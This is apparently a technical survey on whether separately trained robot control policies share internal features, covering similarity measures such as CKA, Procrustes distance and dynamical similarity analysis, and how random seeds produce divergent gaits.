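# Do robot control policies learn the same internal features? Universality across bodies, random seeds and network designs

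## What it would mean for policies to share features

A robot control policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers sometimes find activity inside these networks that tracks a recognisable quantity, such as the robot's speed or body tilt. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal features. It is still largely unknown whether this holds for control policies, because most studies examine one policy, or several policies for one robot.

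For example, in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) trained a network to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walk in simulation, then commanded seven forward speeds between 0.8 and 2.0 metres per second. They recorded the activity of 128 memory cells in the network and averaged it over a stride at each speed. They set aside the two directions of greatest variation, which mostly trace the stride itself, and looked for the combination of the next ten along which the seven averages spread out most. This gave them a "speed axis", along which faster and slower walks occupy different positions.

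Rush and colleagues partly answer whether a second walking policy would also have a speed axis. They trained more agents from different random starting weights and found that the absolute activations differed but the structure was nearly identical. Those agents all had the same robot, sensors, reward and network design, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen on a two-legged machine. Finding a speed axis in a second network is also weak evidence of a shared feature by itself, because the search method returns a best direction for any network whose average activity changes with speed at all.

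### How a policy works and how it learns

The observation is the list of numbers a policy receives at each step. For ANYmal it had 176 entries: the body's velocity, rotation and orientation, the commanded velocity, the angles and speeds of twelve joints, and 140 depth measurements of the ground. The action is the list of numbers the policy outputs, here twelve joint torques, three for each leg. Other policies output target joint angles, and a simple controller computes the torques from them.

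The hidden layers between observation and action are rows of artificial neurons, and each neuron combines the outputs of the row before. The neurons' outputs are the network's activations. Unlike a feed-forward network, a recurrent network also carries an internal state from one step to the next, which lets past observations influence the present action.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewards vary in how much of the behaviour they prescribe. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with nineteen terms, ranging from velocity errors to the distance between the feet, while one task in *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a framework for simulating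 animal movement, rewards a target forward speed and leaves gait and posture open. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions of a demonstrator, who may be a human operator or another policy.

In this report, a feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that tracks some property of the world, the robot or the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the linear case, in which a feature is a fixed direction φ. If h(x) is the list of activations that observation x produces, the projection φᵀh(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers use the term for different things, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among them.

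A feature can enter a network in several ways, and how it enters affects what we can conclude from finding it in other networks. ANYmal's inputs include body velocity, so the speed axis may be partly a copy of a sensor reading. Many policies for real robots lack that input. The quadruped controller in *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026) omits it because the physical robot cannot measure its linear velocity directly. The policy in *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) receives its last three actions instead, because velocity estimates drift when they are computed from the robot's inertial sensor.

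Pan and colleagues also withheld speed from their walking policy. A linear readout of the last hidden layer still recovered it with an R² of 0.76 on a humanoid, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. But their training procedure included an extra objective that penalised the network when its internal state failed to predict speed. If two policies share a feature because both copied it from a sensor, or because both sets of designers trained for it, the match is weak evidence that the task itself pushes networks towards the same solution.

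A policy can also contain a feature without acting on it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tested whether features affect behavior in large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They held groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" at fixed values while a simulated robot arm worked. The "fast" groups produced movements 27.73% larger on average than the "slow" groups. Changing the neurons' activity in this way gives evidence that they affect movement, which recording their activity alone cannot provide.

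### The universality claim and its two forms

The modern statement of universality comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weighted connections join them into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out a recognisable computation. Their third proposal, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had seen neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in several image networks with different designs.

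Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and raised a problem with the usual way of collecting it. Two neurons in different networks can rise and fall together while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs. The same problem arises with walking policies. The ANYmal policy took about 1.8 strides a second at its slowest test speed and 2.3 at its fastest, so on those recordings a feature for forward speed in one policy would correlate well with a feature for stride frequency in another. To tell them apart, a researcher needs situations in which speed and stride frequency don't rise together, such as short, quick steps at low speed.

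*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues tested both forms of universality on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. The networks consistently represented each element as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Several families of matrices can do this, and the random seed affected which families a network used, how many it used and the order in which it learned them. The network that the researchers examined most closely used two of the six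 non-trivial families. They took the results as support for the weak form and evidence against the strong one.

In the weak form, two control policies contain the same information but arrange it differently. For example, one policy might have a direction that rises in proportion to forward speed, while another has one direction for stride length and a second for stride frequency. Speed is the product of stride length and stride frequency, so the second policy contains the information, but no single direction in it is proportional to speed. In a milder rearrangement, both policies could have a speed direction that lies along one neuron in the first and runs across forty neurons in the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in language models, where feature directions from two seeds match only after a rotation.

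The strong form also requires policies to use their shared features in the same way. Two policies could both have a direction in activation space that clearly represents speed, but use it through different circuits. When the robot is moving too slowly, one policy might lengthen its stride while the other steps more often.

### The axes along which policies differ

Two policies can differ in at least five respects:

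- **Seed:** the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including the initial weights and the exploration noise.
- **Training method:** reinforcement or imitation learning, for instance.
- **Network design:** the number and type of layers, and whether the network has memory.
- **Observation space:** the quantities that the policy receives.
- **Body, or morphology:** the robot's links, joints, masses and actuators.

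Policies can also differ in task, and those trained for different tasks may not be as similar as those that differ only in seed. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, compared first-layer weights among policies for one humanoid, the Unitree G1. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, policies for the same motion with different seeds scored 0.92 to 0.94, while policies for different motions (walking, dancing and a spin kick) scored 0.69 to 0.82. Two random sets of initial weights already score about 0.5, so the drop is larger than it looks.

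Agreement between seeds may come from anything the training runs share, such as the sensors, the reward or the robot. Changing the body removes several of these common causes at once. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of training methods for legged robots, the observation tables list 235 numbers for the four-legged robots, which have twelve joints, and 256 for the Unitree H1 humanoid, which has nineteen. The extra entries are joint positions, joint velocities and previous actions. The first weight matrix therefore has a different shape, and the fifth joint of one machine does not naturally correspond to the fifth joint of the other. Comparing policies across bodies thus also means comparing them across observation spaces, and nearly always across initial weights and gaits.

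*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar nesting for language models, in which changing the architecture also changes the initialisation and training path. The paper therefore judges agreement between architectures against agreement between two seeds of one architecture. Because of this nesting, if features recurred across bodies in policies with unrelated initial weights, that would be some reason to expect them to recur across seeds, whereas recurrence across seeds gives much less reason to expect it across bodies.

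Some experiments hold one factor fixed to isolate another, which limits what they can show. Cheng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning by training each imitating policy on the behaviour of a reinforcement-trained one. Both policies in each pair started from the same initial weights. The resemblance between them shows that a second training method can preserve or recreate a structure from a shared starting point, but it does not establish that the two methods would produce similar structures from unrelated initial weights.

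Even "observation space" and "body" hide a further variable, the conventions in which engineers describe a robot. A description file has to settle which direction of rotation counts as positive at each joint, which pose counts as zero, and in what order the joints appear. None of these choices alters the machine. Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, rewrote such files for policies of the MetaMorph type, each of which controls many simulated robots. They measured the average return, the total reward over an episode:

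| Test condition | Average return |
|---|---|
| 80 familiar robots, original descriptions | 4030.6 |
| 98 new robots | 1489.6 |
| The same 80 familiar robots, rewritten descriptions | 51.6 |

Reversing the joint directions alone reduced performance to 3.6% of its original level, while moving the zero points reduced it to 97.7%. When Malladi and colleagues converted the inputs and outputs back to the original conventions, the unchanged weights reproduced the original return exactly in all 2,400 test cases.

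These are measurements of behaviour, so they do not reveal which features the policies had. They do show that comparing features can mislead, because two policies that learned under opposite sign conventions could carry out the same computation and still look unrelated near their inputs and outputs. A study that finds different features in two robots has to rule this out before attributing the difference to their bodies.

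### Separate training and joint training

Universality is about whether separately trained policies arrive at the same features, for example when one team trains a network for a quadruped and another team trains one for a humanoid. A different question, easily confused with this one, is whether a single network trained on many robots uses common features for all of them or a separate set for each. Much of the robotics literature on shared representations is about this second question or, like *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), about how to build such representations deliberately.

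Joint training encourages a policy to use the same features for different robots, while separate training does not. In *CHORUS* (2026), one policy controls every robot in a team. Each training batch mixes examples from the different robots, and a short text prompt identifies the one the policy is controlling. All the examples adjust the same weights, so a feature that helps with one robot is available for the others. However, joint training does not guarantee sharing, because the network can use the prompt to treat each robot as a special case.

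Evidence from jointly trained models is mixed even on whether a single model represents different robots in the same way. *CIALLO* (2026) presents a map of one such model's internal representations. Five simulated robots with a common set of tasks occupy a broad shared region, while three others occupy more distinct regions that partly overlap. The differences may reflect tasks and surroundings as much as bodies, and according to the paper, distances between clusters on this type of map have no direct meaning.

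Good performance is even less direct evidence of shared features. In *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), a model trained jointly on several tasks and robots succeeded in 91.67% of trials, compared with 86.67% for separately fine-tuned single-task policies. The developers suggest that the robots have common patterns of interaction, such as reaching and grasping. That would explain the gain, but so might the larger and more varied training data.

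The single-task policies in the RynnBrain comparison were fine-tuned separately, but they all started from one pretrained model and may have inherited shared features from it. Häon and colleagues found that robot training left much of what a pretrained model had learned in place, with fewer than a quarter of the neurons they studied rewired to predict actions. Similar features in two policies fine-tuned from the same model are therefore poor evidence that control tasks lead networks to those features independently.

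### What depends on the answer

Interpretability is useful in robotics because a robot's behaviour often does not show what caused it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An observer can see the error but cannot tell which part of the network's processing produced it. If features recur across policies, an engineer who has traced such a failure in one policy knows where to begin with the next; otherwise, every new policy has to be interpreted from scratch.

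Interpreting each policy from scratch would be a heavy burden, because policies are quick to train. Pan and colleagues trained theirs in under three hours on a single workstation, and any change of sensor, reward or robot may require a new one. Interpretation is harder to speed up. Häon and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features, partly because they need a lot of data and robot data are scarce.

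Researchers disagree about how much would be lost without universality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since each network could have its own unrelated procedures. Olah and colleagues thought the work could continue, but that researchers would have to limit detailed study to a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year. Chughtai and colleagues argued that researchers should in that case focus on automated methods that work directly on the models people use.

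The milder view fits robotics better. A manufacturer with thousands of identical machines has good reason to understand the one policy that runs them, even if nothing learned from it applies elsewhere. If only the weak form holds, a list of important neurons would be useless for the next policy, but researchers could still reuse the list of quantities to look for and the recorded situations in which to look for them.

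## Degrees of sameness and how to measure them

Two policies can be "the same inside" in several senses. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they may:

1. behave in the same way;
2. contain the same variables, so that a simple readout can recover them from either network;
3. arrange situations in the same geometry, up to a linear map;
4. have interchangeable parts;
5. update their internal states by the same rule;
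6. use a feature for the same purpose, so that changing it has the same effect in both.

A pair of policies can meet a later condition but fail an earlier one, so each sense of sameness needs its own test.

### Behaviour and decodable variables

Two policies behave in the same way if they output the same actions in the same situations, but their internal activations can still differ greatly. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed a linear network with one hidden layer. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations, and a second matrix W₂ turns those into the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged because the two changes cancel, but it can make the hidden activations very different. In one demonstration, a network placed items correctly in a hierarchy while the items' hidden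 activations formed the shape of an elephant.

Extra constraints on the network reduce this freedom. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, the training data determine how similar any two items' hidden-layer representations are, so these solutions differ only by rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushes networks towards representations that reflect the task, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Engineers often add noise to a robot's sensor readings during training. If this result carries over to control, that practice alone would not make policies learn similar representations.

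Recurrent networks trained on the same task also solve it in different ways. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* describes 90 networks that learned to judge whether three numbers add up to a multiple of three. Some stored the running total in the timing of an oscillation. Others moved between fixed points (internal states that the network's update leaves unchanged) arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. The networks differed in activation function, time constant and noise level as well as seed, so the seed may not explain all of this variety.

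A variable is decodable if a probe, a small model trained to predict it from a policy's activations, can recover it. Two policies from which the same variable is decodable may still store it in different forms or not use it to choose actions.

### Geometry

To compare geometry, a researcher presents the same n situations to both policies and records a table of activations for each. Table X has one row per situation and one column per neuron of the first policy. Table Y does the same for the second, which may have a different number of neurons. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher can compute linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks:

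CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA measures how similar the first policy's internal features are for each pair of situations, does the same for the second policy, and compares the two sets of similarities. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance instead turns one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the remaining gap:

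d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q restricts it to rotations and reflections. The search includes reflections because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) points out that renumbering them can amount to a reflection. If one policy has fewer neurons, columns of zeros make up the difference.

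Suppose two policies have two neurons each, and the bank of situations contains four stages of a stride. The first policy's hidden states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The second policy has the same states rotated by 45 degrees, which gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 in the first policy and 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71 in the second. The correlation between them is 0.71, and no other pairing of neurons across the two policies has a higher one.

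CKA, by contrast, is exactly 1. XᵀX and YᵀY both equal twice the identity matrix, and XᵀY is twice a rotation matrix, so the numerator and denominator are both 8. The Procrustes distance is 0, because rotating the second set back by 45 degrees makes it match the first.

Either answer can be useful, depending on the question. An engineer who hopes to find one policy's "speed neuron" in another policy needs the correlation of 0.71, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure that keeps this information about single neurons. Someone asking whether the two networks distinguish the same situations needs CKA.

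Now stretch the first policy's states along one axis, to (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). A linear map still converts one set into the other without error, but CKA between them falls to 0.86. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) builds a whole family of distances from this choice of which alignments to permit. The common measures make it as follows:

| Measure | Ignores | Responds to |
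|---|---|---|
| Correlation between single neurons | Rescaling of each neuron | Rotation |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Unequal stretching |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection | Uniform scaling, unequal stretching |
| Angular form of Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Unequal stretching |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Any invertible linear map | Nonlinear warping |

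Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are situations, a measure that ignores every invertible linear map generally gives the same score whatever the layer represents. They also trained ten image networks from different initial weights and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of canonical correlation at most 15.1%.

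Similar geometry implies similar decodable variables, within limits. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree on average over many decoding tasks, and that Procrustes distance gives an upper bound on how far those readouts differ.

However, an average can hide a difference in how two policies represent one variable. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If two policies share a stride direction with variance 1, and each has a second direction with variance 0.1 that is unrelated to the other's, CKA is still 0.99. Rush and colleagues found ANYmal's speed axis only after setting aside the two largest directions of variation, so two walking policies could score close to 1 without sharing a speed axis.

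Similar geometry also does not imply similar behaviour. The later layers of two policies can map the same hidden states to different actions, so one policy may speed up where the other slows down.

### Interchangeable parts

A more practical test, called stitching, is to join the first part of one policy to the last part of another and see whether the combined policy can still control the robot. Researchers usually place a fitted linear map between the two parts. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how the quality of a least-squares fit between two layers can itself serve as a similarity score.

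If the stitched policy works, the first part supplies the information that the last part needs, in a form that the map can translate. Their geometries can differ, since the map can rotate and stretch. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the last part may amplify a low-variance direction that hardly affects CKA and turn a small mismatch into a large error in the action. A very flexible map can make a good result misleading, because the map may perform part of the computation itself.

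### Dynamics

Geometric measures such as CKA don't capture in what order or how fast a recurrent policy moves through its states. In the four-state example, suppose the first policy advances a quarter turn at each time step and the second an eighth. Their states still match at each stage of the stride, so CKA is still 1, but the two policies update their states by different rules.

The mathematical standard for "the same rule" is conjugacy. Let f be the update of one network and g the update of the other. They are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling h of the first network's states as the second's satisfies h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, so that updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating. The usual definition also requires h to be continuous in both directions.

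Finding h directly is hard. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) as an approximate alternative. It has three steps:

1. Record each network's states over time, and join every state to a number of earlier ones. With enough history, a linear rule can approximate a nonlinear system.
2. Compress the result to a fixed number of directions, and fit a matrix A that predicts the next compressed state from the present one.
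3. Rotate or reflect one fitted matrix to match the other, and measure what remains.

The distance is

d(Aₓ, Aᵧ) = min ‖Aₓ − CAᵧC⁻¹‖, over all C with CᵀC = I

C appears twice because a change of coordinates affects the state both before and after the update. The distance between the quarter-turn and eighth-turn policies is 1.08. Two policies that run at different control rates would show a similar gap even if their robots walked identically, so researchers need to resample the recordings to a common time step first.

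Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* that the search can cover rotations and reflections or rotations alone. This choice can also change the measured distance. For example, suppose two policies each have two neurons, and their activity rotates a quarter turn at each time step, clockwise in one policy and anticlockwise in the other. The distance between them is 0 if the search includes reflections and 2.83 if it does not.

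Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks that had to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. All the networks solve this task with eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distance grouped them by architecture, much as CKA had in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), while DSA placed them all close together. A second test used three kinds of network that made decisions by different mechanisms, with inputs tuned so that their average trajectories coincided. Procrustes distance did not distinguish the three kinds, but a classifier using DSA distances separated them almost perfectly.

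DSA only approximates conjugacy, and *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) showed that it can fail in both directions. Some conjugate systems are related by a relabelling that does not appear as a rotation of the fitted matrices, so DSA reports a large distance between them. Some systems that are not conjugate have matrices that rotate into each other exactly, so DSA reports a distance of zero. The paper's alternative method allows only alignments that come from a real relabelling of states, but the user has to supply a family of candidate relabellings. The paper's experiments always used a family that contained the right one, and nobody has such a family for a walking robot.

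A robot's sensor readings also change the network's state at every step, so two policies with the same internal rule can look different to DSA if they receive different observations. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits a second matrix, B, for the effect of the input u, so that the next state is approximately Ax + Bu, and compares A and B separately.

They applied the method to 15 separately trained agents that steered a simulated fly towards the source of an odour. The five best agents responded to their inputs in similar ways, and differently from the five that never succeeded. The two groups' intrinsic dynamics, described by A, did not differ significantly. All 15 agents had the same task and body, so this is evidence about repeated training rather than about different robots.

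Huang and colleagues warn that the two matrices are hard to separate when the input is a linear function of the state. A walking robot comes close to this case because its joint readings follow from its recent actions.

Two networks with the same dynamics may also use them for different purposes. For example, one could use an oscillation to time the legs, while the other uses an equivalent oscillation to time the arms.

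### Causal role

A feature has the same causal role in two policies if changing it alters their actions in the same way. Similarity scores cannot establish this. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits, and 20 more with an added objective that made individual neurons specialise in one digit. The ordinary networks were as similar to the specialised networks as they were to each other, with a CKA of 0.976 in both cases. But a measure of how the neurons divide the work was 0.96 for the ordinary networks and 0.50 for the specialised ones, which relied on more separate pathways. The specialised networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% against 31.8%).

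Interventions give more direct evidence, but their results depend on where the researcher intervenes. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, two large policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They blocked the action-generating step from attending to the instruction. On one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 74.5% to zero, while π0.5's went from 96.0% to 96.5%.

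When the researchers instead blocked the earlier exchange between words and images, π0.5's success rate fell to 11.5%. The instruction affected the actions in both policies, and in π0.5 its influence appears to have passed mainly through the representation of the image.

### State banks

CKA and Procrustes distance compare activations row by row, so each row must represent the same situation for both policies. Recordings of two robots walking freely don't line up this way, because a policy that crouches may never reach the joint angles of one that walks upright, and even small differences between policies change what they sense later. Researchers can solve this with a state bank, a fixed set of situations that they present to every policy.

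However, if every situation in the bank comes from the upright walker, the crouching policy has to process observations that it never encountered in training, and a low score may reflect only that unfamiliarity. Researchers can guard against this by drawing situations from both policies' own walking and reporting the score for each source separately. In simulation, they can also start the robot from each stored state and check that both policies can continue from there.

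Comparing recurrent policies requires short histories of observations instead of single ones, because their activations depend on earlier inputs. One drawback of replaying a recorded history is that the policy's actions no longer affect its next observations.

The bank of situations also has to be large and varied. With 100 linearly independent situations and 128 neurons, a linear map can fit any target perfectly, whatever the network has learned. Recording one walk for longer helps little, because neighbouring time steps are almost identical and each stride resembles the last.

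### Untrained networks as a baseline

Two networks that receive the same inputs can look alike before they have learned anything. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled copies of an image network by adding different random noise to all its weights. CKA was 0.99 between the first layers of the two copies, but only 0.95 between those of the intact network and a version fine-tuned on other images. Images that were similar at the input stayed similar after the first layer of each scrambled copy, which was enough to produce a high score.

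When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each network's similarities that the inputs could predict, the score fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The correction helped mostly in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA distinguished every related pair of networks from random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. In the last four blocks, neither version distinguished more than 4%, perhaps because the trained networks really differed there.

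Control policies are especially prone to this problem because they often have only a few layers, all close to the sensors. Most of the inputs to ANYmal's policy describe the ground, so two untrained networks might well both produce similar activations in situations with similar terrain. A comparison therefore needs pairs of untrained networks with the same designs, sensors and state bank. If the untrained pairs score 0.85 and the trained pairs score 0.90, most of the similarity was present before training.

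### Mirror gaits, unused variables and missing knees

Suppose that two copies of a two-legged robot learn to skip, one leading with its left leg and the other with its right. They earn the same reward, and each has a neuron that tracks whether the leading foot is on the ground. On a bank of four situations, the neurons take these values:

| Situation | Left-leading policy | Right-leading policy | Right-leading policy, situation mirrored |
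|---|---|---|---|
| Left foot on the ground | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both feet on the ground | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither foot on the ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right foot on the ground | 0 | 1 | 0 |

CKA between the two policies is 0. It becomes 1 if the researcher first mirrors every situation for the right-leading policy, swapping the left and right joint readings and reversing the sign of sideways quantities. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore reflections of the activation space, but this reflection is of the body, and it changes the activations that each situation produces.

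These policies arguably share a feature for the leading foot but not for the left foot. A study of such robots should report the score with and without mirroring. It should do the same for the untrained networks, because taking the better of two scores raises the result even for unrelated networks.

The second hard case is a policy that contains a variable but never uses it. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, irrelevant inputs can enter the hidden layer as long as the output weights cancel their effect. For example, two policies might both pass the battery level into their hidden layers, where a probe could read it, although neither changes its actions based on it. The policies share a decodable variable and perhaps some geometry, but the variable has no causal role in either. Researchers can establish that a variable is unused only in the situations they test, since a feature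 that detects slipping may have no effect until the ground is wet.

The third case is a feature for knee angle when the other robot has telescopic legs and no knees. The two policies cannot share that feature, but they could share one for leg length, which the first robot changes by bending its knee and the second by retracting its leg. To test this, researchers would pair situations by leg length, speed and stage of the stride, and translate each pair into the two robots' own sensor readings. They should choose the shared quantity before looking at the activations, because with enough freedom to redefine the feature they could find a counterpart in almost any network. If the second robot instead moved on fixed wheels, it would have no leg length either, so the absence of the feature would not be evidence against universality.

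## Random seeds and divergent gaits

Copies of the same robot can learn different gaits even when the seed is the only difference between their training runs. In supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs, the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, but every run learns from the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions generate the examples, so the seed also influences what there is to learn from:

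1. The seed fixes the initial weights and the exploration noise, which together determine the robot's first movements.
2. Those movements determine which situations the robot encounters and which rewards it receives.
3. The training algorithm makes the movements that scored best more likely.
4. The updated policy collects the next batch of data, mostly from situations close to those it already reaches.

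Small early differences can grow through this loop. In an essay on reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) describes a training run in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged cheetah confined to a vertical plane, ended up moving forward on its back. He guesses that random exploration first led the policy to fall forward, which scored better than standing still. In his account, one strong push then turned the fall into a backflip, which scored slightly more. Once the cheetah was consistently landing on its back, pushing itself along from there was easier to learn than getting up and running.

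Differences in exploration alone can produce different gaits. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained policies with 100 seeds on each of six simulated tasks. Every policy started with all its weights at zero, so the runs differed only in the random changes the algorithm tried and the randomness of the simulator. On some seeds the humanoid learned to hop on one leg, and on others it learned to walk backwards or move in a swirling motion.

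### Seeds and learning curves

The best-known early warnings about random seeds were about scores. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested the algorithms TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tuned the settings, ran ten trials that differed only in seed, and averaged them in two groups of five. For TRPO on HalfCheetah, the two average curves of reward against training time did not overlap. A t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. On Hopper, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

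*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) made the result widely known. It reports the same t and p values for HalfCheetah, and the two papers share three authors, so their results probably come from the same ten runs and should count as one piece of evidence.

Both groups of five came from the same algorithm with the same settings, so the significant result was a false alarm about a difference between methods. The split was only one of 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that such a false alarm can happen, but not how often. *GEP-PG* (2018) ran DDPG 40 times on each of two tasks and repeatedly compared random groups of 20 runs. Depending on the test and the measure, 0% to 5% of the comparisons found a significant difference, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Averages over 20 seeds were therefore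 fairly stable, even though individual runs varied widely.

Interpretability researchers usually examine individual policies, so variation between runs matters more to them than how stable the average is. The policy they examine may also be atypical. When *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to reproduce published scores for another algorithm, SAC, keeping only the best five of 30 seeds brought its results closer to those scores.

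### Different gaits from the same reward

Scores alone cannot show how much behaviour varies between seeds, because two runs with different scores may have learned the same gait with different skill. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) looked at the movements themselves. They trained three simulated robots to cross obstacle courses, with a reward based mainly on forward speed. The two simpler robots, a flat two-legged walker and a quadruped, behaved much the same across seeds. The behaviour of the humanoid, which has 21 powered joints, varied significantly. Some variants learned more slowly or scored worse, but others did not, which Heess and colleagues took as a sign of alternative solutions.

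Policies trained for the same quadruped can also produce different gaits. In *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators*, Zhang, Heim and colleagues (2024) trained policies for the Mini Cheetah robot ten times under each of several conditions. In most conditions, the robot often walked on two or three legs and dragged the others or held them in the air. The idle leg varied between training runs and was the right front leg in some policies and the left front in others. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a four-legged robot rewarded for reaching a target position learned to travel diagonally, in a fixed direction that differed between training runs.

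None of these studies counted how many seeds produced each gait. The nearest thing to a count comes from a study of rolling. In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) trained 90 policies to roll simulated infants aged one to nine months from back to front. The reward did not specify a direction, yet each policy rolled only left or only right.

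Philipp and colleagues also sorted the rolls of the six- and nine-month-old bodies into patterns by how the limbs moved relative to the torso. Fewer than 20% of these 54 policies used a single pattern over 100 test episodes, although the episodes differed only in small changes to the starting posture. Variation within one policy can therefore look like variation between seeds. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same problem with Atari scores. Ten seeds sometimes had similar, wide score distributions, but they would have looked different if each had been judged on only a few plays of a game.

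### Seeds on a real robot arm

Imitation learning uses fixed demonstrations, which removes one source of divergence. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how much variation remains on a physical robot by training four policies to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, except for their pretrained image encoders. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models already trained on other robot data. Each trained network attempted the task from the same ten arrangements of the balls.

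Cowling trained SmolVLA with four seeds at each amount of data:

| Demonstrations | Successes out of 10, by seed | Attempts in which the arm never started, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3, 9, 3, 6 | 1, 0, 5, 2 |
| 200 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 8, 7, 4, 0 |

Cowling used an exact test of homogeneity, which gives the probability of results at least this uneven if all the seeds had the same true success rate. For SmolVLA's successes, this probability was 0.022 at 50 demonstrations and 0.057 at 200. For ACT's four seeds, it was between 0.27 and 1.00 at four of the five dataset sizes. At 100 demonstrations, it was 0.049, because one seed scored 7 and the other three scored 10 each. Cowling ran 20 such tests without correcting for their number, so he would expect about one p-value that low by chance. He concluded that ACT's seeds differed no more than expected by chance.

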